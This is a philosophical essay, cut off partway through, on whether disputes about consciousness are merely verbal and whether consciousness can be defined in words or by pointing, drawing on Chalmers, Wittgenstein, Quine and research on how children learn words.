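When several people use one word with different meanings, they can falsely appear to agree as well as to disagree. In *Paradox and cross purposes in recent work on consciousness* (2001), Block reviewed a special issue of *Cognition* in which some contributors thought that researchers were converging on one version of the global workspace theory. He replied that it wasn't clear that the contributors were all writing about the same phenomenon, and he found three concepts of consciousness among them.

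Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), offers a way to find out whether a dispute is about more than words. He begins with William James's story of a squirrel that clings to a tree trunk while a man walks round the tree. The squirrel moves too, so the trunk is always between them and they always face each other. Does the man go round the squirrel? If "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, he does. If it means being in front of it, then on its right, then behind it, then on its left, he doesn't. People who agree about where the man and the squirrel were at every moment can disagree only about what the phrase means.

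James settled the matter by defining the phrase in two ways, but people can have a verbal dispute without being able to define their terms. In *Moby-Dick*, Ishmael insists that a whale is a fish, though he knows it has lungs and warm blood. He and Linnaeus can agree completely about what whales are like, and we can see that they differ only about the word "fish" without either of them defining it.

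Chalmers's method of elimination tests whether a dispute is verbal without requiring anyone to define the disputed word. The people arguing stop using the word and its obvious synonyms, then look for something they still disagree about that was part of the original dispute. If they find it, they had a real disagreement and can now discuss it more clearly. If they can't, the dispute was probably verbal.

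Suppose Ana says snails are conscious and Ben says they aren't. They agree to stop using the word "conscious". Ana says a snail pulls in its tentacles when something touches them, crawls towards food, and is sometimes active and sometimes dormant. Ben accepts all of this. He explains that he only meant that nothing hurts a snail, and Ana says she has no opinion about that. They have no disagreement left, so their dispute was verbal.

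When two people give rival accounts of what something is, Chalmers suggests replacing the word for it with two new ones that differ only by a subscript. Ana and Ben can use "conscious₁" for being awake and responsive and "conscious₂" for having experiences. They agree that an active snail is conscious₁, and Ben believes that no snail is conscious₂. They could add "conscious₃" for having information available for reasoning and the control of action. If Ben thinks a smell only triggers a fixed reaction in a snail, and Ana thinks the snail can use the information in several ways, they have found a real disagreement, which they can investigate by observing snails.

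Ben may have a different sort of argument with Carla, who says that snails are conscious because it hurts them to be trodden on. Ben denies that it hurts them, so the two could stop using the word "conscious" and still disagree. The sentence "snails are conscious" comes up in both arguments, but only Ana's first dispute with Ben is verbal. As Chalmers says, to decide whether a question is verbal, we have to look at who is arguing and what they already agree about.

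Ana might still ask which of the three is really consciousness. Chalmers thinks that once people agree about the properties of conscious₁, conscious₂ and conscious₃, this can only be a question about how people use an English word, which linguists can answer by studying usage. He accepts that such questions sometimes matter, since a good deal may depend on what the law counts as murder. If a law protected "conscious animals", a court would have to decide which sense applied. Its decision could determine whether snails were protected, but it wouldn't add to anyone's knowledge of what goes on in a snail.

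*Chalmers's Subscript Gambit, the Importance of Topics, and Lack of Control*, a chapter by the philosopher Herman Cappelen, accepts that the method is helpful but makes two criticisms. The first is that Chalmers has no theory of topics, or account of when people whose words differ in meaning are still discussing the same subject. Ana can answer three questions with subscripts and still wonder whether any of them was the one that made her curious about snails. The second is that Chalmers assumes we control what our words mean. Ana and Ben can announce that "conscious₂" means "having experiences", but the new word will be no clearer than "experiences", whose meaning they didn't choose.

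### Where the words run out

Ben and Carla read everything about the nerves and behaviour of snails and come to agree about all of it. Carla still says that treading on a snail hurts it, and Ben still says that it doesn't. Following Chalmers, they try to state their disagreement without the word "hurts". Carla says that the snail feels something, so they give up "feels" too, and then "experience" and "what it is like". After that, neither of them can say what they disagree about.

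By the ordinary rule, this would be a sign that the dispute was verbal, but Chalmers allows an exception. If a language has only one moral word, "good", and its speakers give it up, they no longer have the vocabulary to express a moral disagreement, but that doesn't prove that they never had one. Chalmers calls a dispute "bedrock" when it is about more than words but nobody can explain what is at issue in more basic terms.

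Chalmers thinks few disputes are like this. Two people who agree on everything about a vehicle except whether to call it a car differ only about a word. His candidates for bedrock concepts include the moral "ought", existence and phenomenal consciousness. The word "conscious" also has uses that are not bedrock, such as Ana's. Chalmers admits that he has no foolproof way to identify bedrock concepts, and that philosophers who think consciousness is nothing more than certain functions of the mind will not accept phenomenal consciousness as one. Dennett, for example, held that once we have explained those functions, any further question about consciousness is empty.

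If consciousness is a bedrock concept, we can't easily tell from what people call conscious whether they mean the same thing. Chalmers imagines two thoughtful, well-informed communities, one that says only humans are conscious and another that says flies are. A charitable listener might conclude that they use the word differently, because otherwise one of them must be badly wrong. Chalmers replies that they may well have the same concept and that one of them may be badly wrong.

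People can also stop separating senses too early. Clark argues in *Phenomenal consciousness so-called* that the term "phenomenal consciousness" is itself obscure, and he separates a sense that concerns knowledge from one that doesn't. If he is right, Ben and Carla should try another pair of subscripts before deciding they have reached bedrock.

Cohnitz (2020) makes two objections in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*. The first is to Chalmers's view that verbal disputes arise because the speakers have different beliefs, perhaps unspoken, about what a word means. This view explains some cases well. For example, a German speaker may deny that the world has more than seven billion people because he thinks the English "billion" means a million million, like the German *Billion*. But Cohnitz points out that young children use words competently before they can think about what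 words mean, so speakers don't need such beliefs. This objection doesn't affect the method of elimination, since two people can stop using a word whether or not they have beliefs about its meaning.

His second objection is more serious because it concerns bedrock. He borrows Chalmers's example of two apples on a table. Humans say there are two objects, while Martians say there are three because they also count the pair as an object. The two sides can try to settle this by saying there are two h-objects and three m-objects. But suppose each side has its own basic concept of existence and can't acquire the other's. The human will insist there are really no m-objects, and the Martian will insist there are. No change of vocabulary will help them, so by Chalmers's test the dispute looks real. Cohnitz thinks they are still talking past each other and calls this a deep conceptual disagreement. He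 concludes that Chalmers lets philosophical disputes "off the hook too easily", since philosophers nearly always argue about basic concepts.

Like the human and the Martian, Ben and Carla may each have a basic concept of hurting that the other lacks. Cohnitz would ask what each would apply the word to in every situation they could imagine, after full reflection. If their answers still differed, he would say that they meant different things by it. But Chalmers's two communities suggest that comparing their answers could mislead us. Carla may say that it hurts the snail and Ben that it doesn't, even though they know the same facts about its nerves and mean the same thing by "hurts". Whether they mean the same thing depends on whether there is anything more to find out about the snail once they have completely described its nerves and behaviour, and they disagree about that.

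## Can consciousness be defined in other words?

When Ben and Carla tried to say what they disagreed about, they could replace each word they gave up only with another that meant much the same. Definitions of consciousness can easily become circular in the same way. Consciousness might be defined as awareness, awareness as having experiences, experiences as what only sentient beings have, a sentient being as one that has qualia, and qualia as the felt qualities of conscious experience. A reader can work out what these words mean only if she already knows one of them.

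Philosophers have long found consciousness difficult to define. In *The Sad and Sorry History of Consciousness*, Hacker quotes Descartes as writing that it would be pointless to define white for a blind person, and that we need only doubt and think to know what doubt and thought are. In the eighteenth century, Thomas Reid held that consciousness "cannot be logically defined". Sir William Hamilton quotes Reid in his *Lectures on Metaphysics* (1859) and agrees, saying that we know perfectly well what consciousness is but cannot "without confusion, convey to others a definition of what we ourselves clearly apprehend".

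Hamilton thought that to define a thing we must place it in a wider class, as when we call a tiger a kind of cat, and he could find no wider class for consciousness. The philosopher Thomas Brown had defined it as a feeling, but Hamilton objected that Brown could explain a feeling only as something we are conscious of. Others had called consciousness a kind of knowledge or belief. Hamilton answered that we are conscious of everything we know or believe, so consciousness is the wider class.

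This argument works only if there are no unconscious mental states, but in a later lecture Hamilton argues that a mind holds a great deal of knowledge outside consciousness, such as a language that someone has learned but isn't using, or one that a patient has forgotten and recovers in a fever. If knowledge and perception can be unconscious, then conscious states do belong to a wider class. The subliminal perception of a word and the conscious perception of it are both perceptions, for example. A definition could therefore begin with mental states in general and say what sets the conscious ones apart, though it is difficult to do this without using a word from the circle.

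Hamilton also argued that consciousness is the source of all explanation, so we would need a second consciousness to explain it. But we also need language to define anything, and dictionaries define the word "language".

### Parts, functions and synonyms

Schwitzgebel agrees that consciousness resists the usual kinds of definition, so he prefers to define it by example. He rules out an analytic definition because he thinks the concept of phenomenal consciousness is too simple to have parts. He doesn't argue for this, and failing to find parts doesn't prove there are none. Few people could analyse the concept of furniture either, but that doesn't make it simple. In *Phenomenal consciousness so-called*, Clark holds that the states philosophers call phenomenally conscious are "a ragtag lot" of differing complexity, grouped together under an ambiguous term. If so, an analysis would fail because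 there is no single thing to analyse.

Schwitzgebel also has a better reason. Even if the concept has parts, researchers disagree about what they are, so a definition that listed them now would assume that everyone who rejects the list is wrong. Suppose we define a conscious state as one that its owner is aware of being in. Anyone who thinks a newborn baby can feel pain without being aware that it is in pain would then be wrong by definition, and no observation of babies could show otherwise. This is a good reason not to begin with such a definition, but it doesn't rule out reaching one at the end of an inquiry.

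He rejects functional definitions because people disagree about what consciousness does, or whether it does anything. That disagreement might be temporary, as it was with the heart. Before William Harvey published his account of the circulation in 1628, many people would have rejected the now ordinary definition of the heart as the organ that pumps blood. But doctors who disagreed about what the heart did could all find it by opening a chest. Nobody can pick out an experience by looking inside a body, so people who adopt a functional definition of consciousness may end up defining something else without noticing. If they have defined access consciousness, for instance, they still have to show that it is the same thing as experience.

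Schwitzgebel's objection to synonyms is narrower. He was replying to Keith Frankish, a philosopher who denies that phenomenal consciousness exists. Frankish argues that its defenders either give it doubtful properties, such as being non-physical, or reduce it to much less than they meant, such as a disposition to make certain judgements. Frankish could say the same of "qualia" or "stream of experience", so Schwitzgebel couldn't answer him by replacing one term with another. A synonym may be good enough for other purposes. A nurse who uses "conscious" to mean awake will understand a philosopher better once she learns that he means having experiences, though she may also need to be told that "experiences" here doesn't mean work experience.

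Schwitzgebel reads Block's explanation of phenomenal consciousness as a mixture of synonyms and examples. One of the synonyms is "what it is like", a phrase Block took from Nagel. Philosophers have put more effort into explaining this phrase than any of the other synonyms.

### What it is like

Nagel proposed in 1974 that a creature is conscious if and only if there is something it is like to be that creature, and he stressed that it must be like something "for the organism". Philosophers also apply the phrase "something it is like" to single states, so a headache is conscious if there is something it is like to have it.

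*What-it's-like talk is technical talk* (Owesen, 2023) lists several purposes for which people talk about what things are like. Someone who asks what a film was like may want a judgement, such as "exciting". Someone who asks what Norway is like may want a description, such as "it has fjords and mountains". Someone who says that lemon is like lime is comparing them. And someone who says "you don't know what it's like until you've done it" may mean that you can't yet imagine, recognise or remember doing it. Nagel can't have been asking for a judgement. Someone who has just walked down an ordinary street may say that it was like nothing in particular, but philosophers who use the phrase think that she was having conscious experiences all the way.

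Philosophers disagree about whether Nagel's use of "what it is like" is ordinary English. David Lewis allowed that the words are "ordinary enough", but held that philosophers who use them for qualia give them a special technical sense. Alex Byrne doubted that the phrase has a special use for describing subjectivity, except among analytic philosophers. *'What it is Like' Talk is not Technical Talk* (Farrell 2016) defends the opposite view and collects examples from writers who were not doing philosophy. A 1969 *Boston Globe* article, for example, reported that psychedelic artists tried to portray what it's like to "see sounds" and "taste colors" on LSD.

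Owesen, who thinks the phrase is technical, replies that the journalist may have meant only that the art resembled such an experience in some other way, perhaps by producing a similar reaction. That is possible, but most readers would surely take the journalist to mean how it feels. Owesen also discusses an experiment in which Daniel Gregory and colleagues told a version of the story of Mary, the colour scientist, to people unfamiliar with philosophy. Most said that Mary learns what it is like to see red when she first sees a red tomato. Some explained that nobody can imagine a colour they have never seen, and Owesen concludes that they were thinking of an ability to imagine or recognise red. But they may have thought that Mary lacked the ability because she had never had the experience, which is close to what philosophers say about her.

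His main argument is that the disagreement among philosophers is easier to explain if the phrase is technical. Some of them could then think it ordinary because they confuse their own use with the everyday ones. If the phrase is ordinary, he can find no good explanation of why others think it technical. A practice that Gottlieb (2020) mentions in *Replies to Commentators* might explain why they do. Gottlieb thinks that the phrase is a good way of pointing to consciousness and not much more. But many supporters of higher-order theories, which say that a state is conscious when a person represents herself as being in it, use the phrase as an argument for their theory, and some think that it entails the theory. A philosopher who sees colleagues draw such strong conclusions from an everyday phrase may well suspect that they have given it a special meaning.

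Stoljar (2016), in *The Semantics of 'What it's like' and the Nature of Consciousness*, explains how the phrase "what it's like" could be ordinary English and still have a definite meaning. On his analysis, "There is something it is like for Ana to have a headache" relates an event, Ana's having a headache, to a person, Ana. It means that the event affects her in some experiential way, or more simply, that she feels some way because of it. The person affected need not be the one with the headache, since we can also ask what it is like for a mother when her son has one.

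Stoljar then puts this into Nagel's definition. A state is conscious if, by its nature, a person in it feels some way because they are in it. Niikawa (2021), in *Illusionism and Definitions of Phenomenal Consciousness*, contrasts having a headache, which a person feels, with naturally losing a hair, which they don't. The words "by its nature" (Stoljar writes "constitutively") exclude states that only happen to produce a feeling. For example, an unconscious desire to do something wrong might make a person feel sick, but this doesn't make the desire conscious.

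Stoljar denies that Nagel's definition, so understood, is empty. It separates the relevant sense of "conscious" from being awake, using a word that children know, "feels". But "feels" and "experiential" belong to the circle, and Stoljar needs both. Paul Snowdon gave the example of asking what it will be like for the British economy to enter the euro zone. The question is good English, but nobody who asks it thinks the economy will feel anything. Stoljar therefore restricts his analysis to stereotypical contexts, so it helps only a listener who can tell when a speaker has experience in mind.

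If "there is something it is like" is a technical phrase, it helps even less. Niikawa points out that a technical phrase is empty until someone defines it, and then we might as well use that definition for consciousness directly. Owesen illustrates the problem with an invented word. Defining "schnenomenally conscious" as "phenomenally conscious" explains the new word, because some people already know the old one. But the people who know the technical sense of "there is something it is like" are the same people who know "phenomenally conscious", so anyone who uses one to define the other says only that phenomenally conscious states are phenomenally conscious.

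Pete Mandik accepts this conclusion. He regards "what it's like" as one more technical term that sheds no light on "phenomenal", and he asks what philosophers are affirming or denying when they argue about whether phenomenal properties exist. McGinn, in *On What It's Like*, also finds the phrase more or less vacuous, and adds that it suits only some conscious states, roughly the sensations. Mandik's question is fair to ask of someone who can offer only the phrase, but it has less force if ordinary people understand a question about how a headache feels, as they seem to when a doctor asks.

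Hacker objects that the phrase isn't grammatical. If someone asks what it was like to fly a glider, a good answer is "It was wonderful", not "It was like wonderful". So he allows us to conclude that there was something that it was to fly the glider, namely wonderful, but not that there was something it was *like*. This is a reasonable criticism of a clumsy phrase, but the idea can be expressed without the word "like", as when Stoljar says that there is some way the pilot feels.

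Hacker also argues that most experiences have no qualitative character. He would be puzzled if someone asked what it is like to see the buttons on a shirt, because seeing them is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. If smelling lilac is as pleasant as smelling roses, he says, the two experiences differ only in what is smelled. Hacker is treating the question as a request to judge the experience, which Nagel's question was not. When a short-sighted man takes off his glasses, his shirt buttons look blurred. He may not mind, and the buttons are the same as before, but seeing them is different.

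Hacker's remaining objection is to Nagel's question about what it is like to be a bat. We can ask what it is like for a woman to be a soldier, because men can be soldiers too. Hacker says we can't sensibly ask what it is like for a bat to be a bat, because nothing else can be one. If we leave out "for a bat", he thinks we are asking what a bat's life is like, which a zoologist can tell us. But someone who has learned everything the zoologist knows may still wonder how an echo sounds to a bat. The objection also doesn't apply to questions about single states, such as "What is it like to have a headache?", because they contain no such repetition.

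### Does the circle rule out an explanation?

Rosenthal and Weisberg think that some philosophers' concepts of consciousness make the circle unavoidable. They call a concept of consciousness "inscrutable" if it implies that we can explain consciousness only in words that already involve it, and "scrutable" if it leaves open whether we can explain it in other words. One scrutable concept is that a conscious state is a mental state we are aware of being in, which is close to Hamilton's remark that when we feel, we must know that we feel. This concept is scrutable because psychologists may be able to say what it is to be aware of something without mentioning conscious states.

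Rosenthal and Weisberg say that Nagel, Block and Chalmers, among others, use inscrutable concepts. Block, for example, holds that phenomenal consciousness can't be explained in terms of what a state causes, what function it has or what it represents. Scientific explanations of the mind nearly always use such terms, so adopting his concept rules out nearly all of them in advance. This is how Rosenthal and Weisberg account for what Chalmers calls the hard problem, the problem of why and how physical processes in the brain give rise to experience. They think the everyday use of "what it is like" doesn't rule out scientific explanations in this way.

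The criticism is fair when someone simply writes the mystery into a definition. But a person may be unable to define consciousness outside the circle and still expect someone to explain it. Schwitzgebel thinks the concept is simple, yet his best guess is that consciousness is not, in general, inexplicable in physical terms. He asks only that a definition let us wonder for a while how consciousness could arise from matter. He compares this to wondering where the curve y = x² − 2x + 2 crosses the x axis. It never does, because the expression equals (x − 1)² + 1, which is never less than 1, but we can still wonder about it before we do the algebra.

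Nagel, Chalmers and the philosopher Joseph Levine would deny that they have merely stipulated a concept of this kind, and they use thought experiments to argue that we already have one. Nagel says that someone who knew all the physical facts about a bat would still not know what it is like for the bat. Chalmers says that we can easily conceive of zombies. Levine says that we can still ask why a conscious process is conscious, however complete our physical account of it. Rosenthal and Weisberg reply that these arguments require us to imagine a finished science, which we can't do, so our reactions reflect only our present ignorance.

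Rosenthal and Weisberg give water as a precedent. They point out that nobody relying on intuition alone could understand how water could be H₂O. Chemists established that it is, without trying to satisfy the intuition, and people came to accept it. Rosenthal and Weisberg expect a successful theory of consciousness to overcome, in the same way, the feeling that no brain process could be an experience.

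Someone like Ruth, who wanted the pain itself explained, can answer that pain is not like water. Before chemistry, people could describe water by what it does. It falls as rain, freezes in winter and puts out fires. Once scientists could explain why many H₂O molecules together do these things, nobody had a reason to think that water was anything more. We can also describe a headache by its effects, such as making people wince, lie down and take aspirin. But if a theory explained all of these effects, Ruth would still want the pain explained, because she recognises it by how it feels rather than by its effects. On this view, the words for experience are defined by one another because we know experiences by having them, and a definition that avoided all of these words would define something else.

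Some philosophers go further and hold that being in pain reveals the whole nature of pain, and that this nature is not physical. Supporters call this doctrine revelation, and Rosenthal and Weisberg find it implausibly strong. Ruth knows that her head hurts, but it doesn't follow that she knows everything about what hurting is, and people sometimes make mistakes about their own conscious states. Without revelation, Ruth can explain why she can't define pain in other words, but she can't rule out that it is a process in her brain. But Rosenthal and Weisberg are relying on a theory that nobody has yet established, and even once it is established, Ruth may understand every step of it and still ask why her head hurts.

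## What must a listener already understand for a definition to work?

Words for experience are defined in terms of one another, and so are the words in a dictionary, though the circle is much larger. Someone who knows no Hungarian could spend years looking up words in an all-Hungarian dictionary without learning what they mean.

A listener can learn a word from a verbal definition only if she already understands the words in the definition. If she learned those from definitions too, she must have understood other words before them. Because she has learned only a limited number of words, she must have learned the first ones in some other way.

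Pointing seems to be that other way. In the *Blue Book*, dictated in 1933–34, Ludwig Wittgenstein remarks that a verbal definition takes us from one expression to another and so "in a sense gets us no further". An ostensive definition, which defines a word by pointing, seems to get further, because a parent who points to a loaf and says "bread" connects the word with bread.

Augustine had reached a similar view some 1,500 years earlier in *On the Teacher*, a dialogue with his son Adeodatus. *Augustine on Words, Signs, Thought, and Things in De Magistro* (Noone, 2020) quotes his account of learning *caput*, the Latin for "head". At first it was only a noise to him. He heard it many times, noticed when people said it, and worked out that it stood for something he already knew by sight. He concluded that we learn a sign by knowing the thing it stands for, not the other way around.

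### One gesture, many readings

Wittgenstein then asks whether a listener can misunderstand a definition given by pointing. He imagines explaining the made-up word "tove" by pointing to a pencil and saying "this is tove". The listener could take "tove" to mean "pencil", "round", "wood", "hard" or "one".

A listener might nod whether she took "tove" to mean "pencil", "wood", "hard" or "one", but she would go on to use the word differently. If she thinks it means "pencil", she will apply it to a metal propelling pencil but not to a wooden spoon. If she thinks it means "wood", she will apply it to the spoon but not to the metal pencil. If she thinks it means "hard", she will apply it to the pencil, the spoon and a pebble. If she thinks it means "one", she will apply it to any of these things alone but not to a pair of them. The speaker can rule out some meanings by pointing again. Pointing to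 the metal pencil, for instance, rules out "wood" but not "hard" or "round".

Showing an action causes the same trouble. Augustine and Adeodatus consider how to show somebody what walking is. A teacher who is sitting can get up and walk. A teacher who is already walking when asked can only change something, perhaps by speeding up, and the learner may then think "walking" means hurrying. They decide that a teacher can show only what he is not already doing, except perhaps for speaking. Even if the teacher gets up and walks to the window, the learner could take "walking" to mean standing up, crossing a room or moving towards the light.

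Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*, published posthumously in 1953, calls it "perfectly exact" to define "two" by pointing to two nuts and saying "That is called 'two'", even though nobody can point to a number as they can to a loaf. The listener may still suppose that "two" is the name of this particular group of nuts. She might also make the opposite mistake and take a name for the group to be a number. If the speaker points to a man and says his name, she could take it as the word for a colour, a race or even a point of the compass.

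A speaker can prevent some misunderstandings by saying what sort of thing the word names. "This number is called 'two'" rules out the group of nuts, and "this colour is called 'sepia'" rules out the object's shape and material. But this works only if the listener already understands the words "number" and "colour". If she doesn't, the speaker has to explain them, and is back to defining words by other words. Saying that one more definition is always possible doesn't help. The book compares this to denying that a road has a last house because somebody could always build another.

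In an example of Wittgenstein's, someone holds up a chess piece and says "This is the king". A person who has learned the rules without ever seeing a set now knows which piece to move one square at a time. So does a person who learned the game by watching, without learning any rules in words, and is seeing a set with oddly shaped pieces for the first time. For both of them, Wittgenstein says, the place for the word "was already prepared". A person who has never come across a board game learns only that this bit of wood has a name. Marie McGinn (1997), in *Wittgenstein and the Philosophical Investigations*, describes what the first two have as a practical mastery. Similarly, a listener who can already sort and match things by colour is ready to learn "sepia", even if she cannot say what a colour is.

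*Philosophical Investigations* considers the objection that a listener can understand a pointing definition without already mastering a language, by guessing whether the speaker means the colour, the shape or the number. It responds by asking the reader to point to a piece of paper, then to its shape, its colour and its number. The gesture is much the same each time. The reader may say that she concentrated on something different each time, but people attend to a colour in many ways, such as covering the outline with a hand or trying to remember where they saw that blue before.

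Suppose that whenever a speaker explains the word "circle", he follows the outline of a round object with his eyes and has a certain feeling. A listener could watch his eyes, have the same feeling, and still go on to use "circle" for something else. McGinn explains that the speaker counts as pointing to the shape because of the surrounding activity, such as a geometry lesson or a game of fitting pieces into holes.

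The American philosopher W. V. Quine took the difficulty further in 1960. He imagined a linguist studying a language that nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But "gavagai" could also mean an undetached part of a rabbit, or a brief stage in a rabbit's life, since both are present whenever a rabbit is. A speaker could show that "tove" doesn't mean "wood" by pointing to another object, but pointing to a second rabbit wouldn't settle what "gavagai" means, because anyone who points to a rabbit also points to a part and a stage of one.

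The linguist could point to an ear and then to a foot of the same animal and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. If the answer is no, the word probably means a part. But to ask this he needs the native expression for "same", which he also has to work out from what people say and do. He is like the listener who was told "this number" before she knew the word "number".

Quine concluded that there is no fact of the matter about which of these things the word refers to. Williams notes in *Gavagai again* (2008) that other philosophers, including Evans and Fodor, have offered counterexamples. Someone can reject Quine's conclusion and hold that the speaker definitely means rabbits, while accepting that no gesture could have shown this to the linguist.

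### How people manage in practice

Quine's linguist writes "rabbit" without hesitating because he assumes that the people he is studying are enough like him to have a short word for rabbits and none for rabbit parts. *Philosophical Investigations* similarly describes a traveller in a strange country who often has to guess what the inhabitants are pointing out, and sometimes guesses right. She can guess because she already has a language and knows what people usually name. Wittgenstein complains that Augustine described the child as if it were this traveller, "as if it already had a language, only not this one". A child learning its first words has no other language to rely on, so it needs some other help to understand what is being named.

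Some of the help comes from the adult. Baldwin and colleagues tested whether children understood a new word for an object after hearing it under two conditions. In one, the adult who said the word was looking at the object with the child. In the other, the child could hear the adult but not see them, and believed they were on the phone.

According to *Can We Dissociate Contingency Learning from Social Learning in Word Acquisition*, children seemed to learn a new word for an object only from an adult who was looking at the object with them, and not from a voice on the phone. *Pragmatically Framed Cross-Situational Noun Learning Using Computational Reinforcement Models* gives the children's age as 18 to 20 months. If they had simply attached each new sound to whatever was in front of them, they should have learned the word from the voice on the phone too. They seem to have taken the word to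 be about the object only when the speaker was evidently concerned with it.

A simpler explanation may be that an adult sitting nearby kept the children looking. *Selective Attention in Early Word Learning* reports that infants who look at an object for longer while an adult names it are more likely to learn the name. A larger body of research links shared attention to a bigger vocabulary, but *Do the Eyes Have It?*, a systematic review, warns that most of it is correlational. Children who are quick to follow a gaze might be quick to learn words for some other reason.

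At first the adult has to name what the child is already looking at. *Head turning is an effective cue for gaze following* describes studies in which an adult named either that object or a different one that the adult was looking at. Children under two did better than chance only when the adult named the object they were looking at. From 24 months they learned in both situations. Parents seem to allow for this. *Caregivers Use Joint Attention to Support Sign Language Acquisition in Deaf Children* found that when parents first named an unfamiliar object, they waited longer before making the sign and repeated it more often than they did later.

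By their first birthday, infants may also expect things with the same name to have a visible feature in common. In *Labels Direct Infants' Attention to Commonalities during Novel Category Learning*, Althaus and Mareschal (2014) tracked infants' eyes as they looked at a series of new objects that shared one part. Twelve-month-olds learned the category if they heard a phrase with each object, whether or not the phrase contained a name, but sounds that weren't speech did not help. Only the infants who heard a name quickly fixed on the shared part. Eight-month-olds did not learn the category with either kind of phrase.

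The expectation that things with the same name look alike suits "dog" much better than "three", since three balls and three giraffes needn't look alike in any other way. A three-year-old asked for "3 balls" will probably hand over a handful, as if the word meant "some". *The Enigma of Number* points out that even six-month-olds can tell large groups apart when one is twice the size of the other, and that toddlers already know number words have to do with quantity. They therefore have some, but not all, of the understanding that Wittgenstein thought a listener needs before a definition can work.

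*Introducing Mr. Three* tested three explanations for why a child who knows exactly what "one" and "two" mean, and can count to ten, still needs several more months to learn "three". Perhaps she can't easily tell three things from four, or perhaps she notices their shape or colour more than their number. Or she may not realise that the word names an exact number, so on hearing of "the giraffe with three spots", she might think "three" means more than one. The results supported this last explanation for number words, though not for colour words. So real children seem to make a mistake close to the one Wittgenstein imagined with the two nuts, and it can last for months even though they hear number words every day.

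### Checking that a definition has worked

An adult who asks a child for three balls and gets a handful learns that the child doesn't yet understand "three". Wittgenstein proposes a similar test for adults. He shows someone an instrument she has never seen before and says "This is a banjo". The word "guitar" may come into her head, or a picture of a similar instrument, or nothing. He then asks her to pick a banjo from a collection of things. If she picks a banjo, she has understood the word correctly. If she picks some other instrument, she has taken "banjo" to mean any stringed instrument. A definition has succeeded when the listener can apply the word to new cases, whatever passed through her mind when she heard it.

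A test of whether a listener has understood a definition has to include cases that someone with a likely misunderstanding would get wrong. If the banjo is the only stringed instrument in the collection, someone who thinks "banjo" also covers guitars will still pick it. A child who thinks "three" means "some" will get the right answer if there are only three balls in the box. Even a good result is never final, because the listener may go wrong over an instrument that nobody thought to include.

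A learner of English who doesn't know the word "awareness" gets nothing from the definition "consciousness is awareness." Most English speakers know the word, but they can take it in different ways, and their judgments about new cases will show which. A shopkeeper in a deep, dreamless sleep is aware that her rent is due on Friday, in the sense that she knows it, while a man asleep in the next room is dreaming about a fire. A listener who takes "awareness" to mean knowledge would count the shopkeeper as conscious, but one who takes it to mean having experiences would count only the dreamer.

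A listener who takes awareness to mean knowing things will say that the dreamer and the shopkeeper are both conscious. One who takes it to mean responding to one's surroundings will say that neither is. One who takes it to mean having experiences will say that only the dreamer is, which is the answer a philosopher who means phenomenal consciousness is looking for. The philosopher could have avoided the first two readings by saying "felt awareness". But "felt", like "number" in the example of the nuts, rules out other readings only for a listener who already knows how to use the word.

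Ruth and Tom agree about everyday cases, so they would do equally well on the check, even though they disagree about whether there is anything to explain besides the brain's processing. Tom would presumably say that the dreamer is aware of the fire and that the shopkeeper isn't aware of anything. If Ruth adds "felt", he will apply it to the same cases and take it to mean that the brain represents something and can report it. Ruth can then only ask him to attend to his own headache.

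## Can one person point another to an experience?

Two people can't both look at an experience the way they can both look at an object. When a parent points to a loaf and says "bread", parent and child are looking at the same loaf, and each can see that the other is looking. When Ruth asks Tom to attend to his headache, she can tap his forehead but can't point to the headache itself. She can't see what he is attending to, and he can't compare his headache with hers.

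According to *Private Language Problem*, many philosophers assume that two people can't possibly share one and the same immediate sensation. Law (2025), in *A Short Introduction to Wittgenstein's Private Language Argument*, explains the idea with cars. You may own a car exactly like mine, but there are still two cars.

Wittgenstein doubted that two people can never have the same pain. In *Philosophical Investigations* he recalls a man who struck himself on the chest and insisted that nobody else could have *this* pain. Wittgenstein replies that stressing the word "this" doesn't settle what counts as the same pain. On his view, if Ruth and Tom both have a dull ache over the left eye, we may as well say that they have the same headache. But even if he is right, each of them feels only one headache, and they have nothing to inspect together.

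In *Defining Consciousness* (1997), the psychologist Max Velmans asks where someone should point to pick out consciousness. Descartes thought the mind had no location, so the best he could have done was point to the pineal gland, where he believed that mind and body meet. Philosophers who take consciousness to be a state of the brain would point vaguely at the head. Velmans thinks both answers ignore ordinary experience. If you stick a pin in your finger, he argues, the pain is in your finger, so you should point there. An observer who doubts this can check by pricking his own finger.

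Pointing to a pain tells an observer where it is, but he still can't see it. Velmans himself describes a physician who lost an arm in 1926 and afterwards felt the missing hand clenched, with the fingers pressed over the thumb. If he had pointed to where he felt it, a bystander would have seen only empty air. An observer can prick his own finger and feel pain, but he has to assume that the other person's pain is like his.

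Velmans describes a separate difficulty in *Understanding Consciousness*, an interview in Interalia Magazine. We normally point to one of the things we observe, but "consciousness" refers to experience itself, so everything we observe or experience is an example of it. The parent with the crayons could hold a yellow one beside a green one to show the difference. But if Ruth offers her headache as an example of experience and Tom asks for something that isn't one, she can't offer the smell of coffee, the sound of the radio or the sight of the crayons, because those are experiences too. Even if he could look into her mind, he would find nothing there to contrast with her headache.

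Velmans's solution is to contrast being awake or dreaming with dreamless sleep, and being conscious of a particular thing with not being conscious of it. This is less direct than the crayons, because nobody can put dreamless sleep beside a headache and compare them. A surgical patient remembers counting backwards and then the recovery room, and infers that she experienced nothing in between. The contrast also fails to separate experience from access, which was Block's complaint about Searle's definition. But it does show Tom that Ruth isn't talking about headaches in particular.

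### The diary

Instead of trying to show Tom an experience, Ruth could suggest that each of them point to one alone. She attends to her headache and calls *that* an experience, and Tom does the same with his. Each would be attempting a private ostensive definition, which means giving a word its meaning by attending to one's own sensation. Wittgenstein argued that this cannot be done.

He wasn't thinking of secret writing. Samuel Pepys wrote parts of his diary in a code, and later readers worked it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* explains that Wittgenstein meant a language that nobody else could ever understand, because its words refer to sensations that only the speaker can know. He imagines someone trying to start one:

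1. A man wants to record each return of a certain sensation. He can't define it in ordinary words, because other people would then understand the definition.
2. Instead, he concentrates on the sensation and writes "S" in his calendar, as if he were pointing to it inwardly.
3. A definition has to settle how to use a sign from then on. His ceremony therefore works only if it makes him remember the connection correctly in future.
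4. The next week he has a feeling and writes "S" again. All he can go on is that it seems to him to be S. "Whatever is going to seem right to me is right," Wittgenstein writes, and he concludes that we can't talk about "right" here at all.
5. If nothing would count as using "S" wrongly, the man has no rule for using it, and he has written a mark with no meaning.

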